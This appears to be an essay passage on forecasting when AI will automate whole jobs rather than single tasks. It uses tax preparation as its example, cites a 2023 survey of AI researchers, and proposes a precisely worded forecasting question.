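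Naming a job helps because real jobs already come with conditions. An accountant uses certain software, works on the same accounts for months and has to remember what a client said in the spring. An employer can judge the finished accounts without deciding whether the accountant's notes are part of the accountant's mind. The buyer of an AI product can likewise judge its work without deciding how much of the performance comes from the model's weights.

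A system that can do one of a job's tasks may not be able to do the whole job. OpenAI says Astra can fill in a draft tax return from a W-2, the American form that lists a worker's wages. A tax preparer also chases missing documents, notices when this year's figures don't fit last year's, and answers for mistakes. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than the researchers' views of AI.

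Anyone forecasting when AI will automate a named job also has to say how much preparation is fair. One firm might spend six months building a harness around its own procedures and keep two employees to correct the results. Another might replace its staff in March and hire them back in May. People would disagree about whether AI had automated the job in either case.

A better question would be whether, by the end of 2028, a product on general sale will have prepared 95% of a particular firm's tax returns for a whole season, without human correction and at no more than the previous cost. This question specifies how long the performance must last and requires someone to count the failures. The product would need to remember earlier conversations with clients if the work required it, and the seller could use any harness included in the price. The answer would still depend on the choice of firm,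 because returns are much easier to prepare for clients with one employer and no investments than for farmers with income from abroad.
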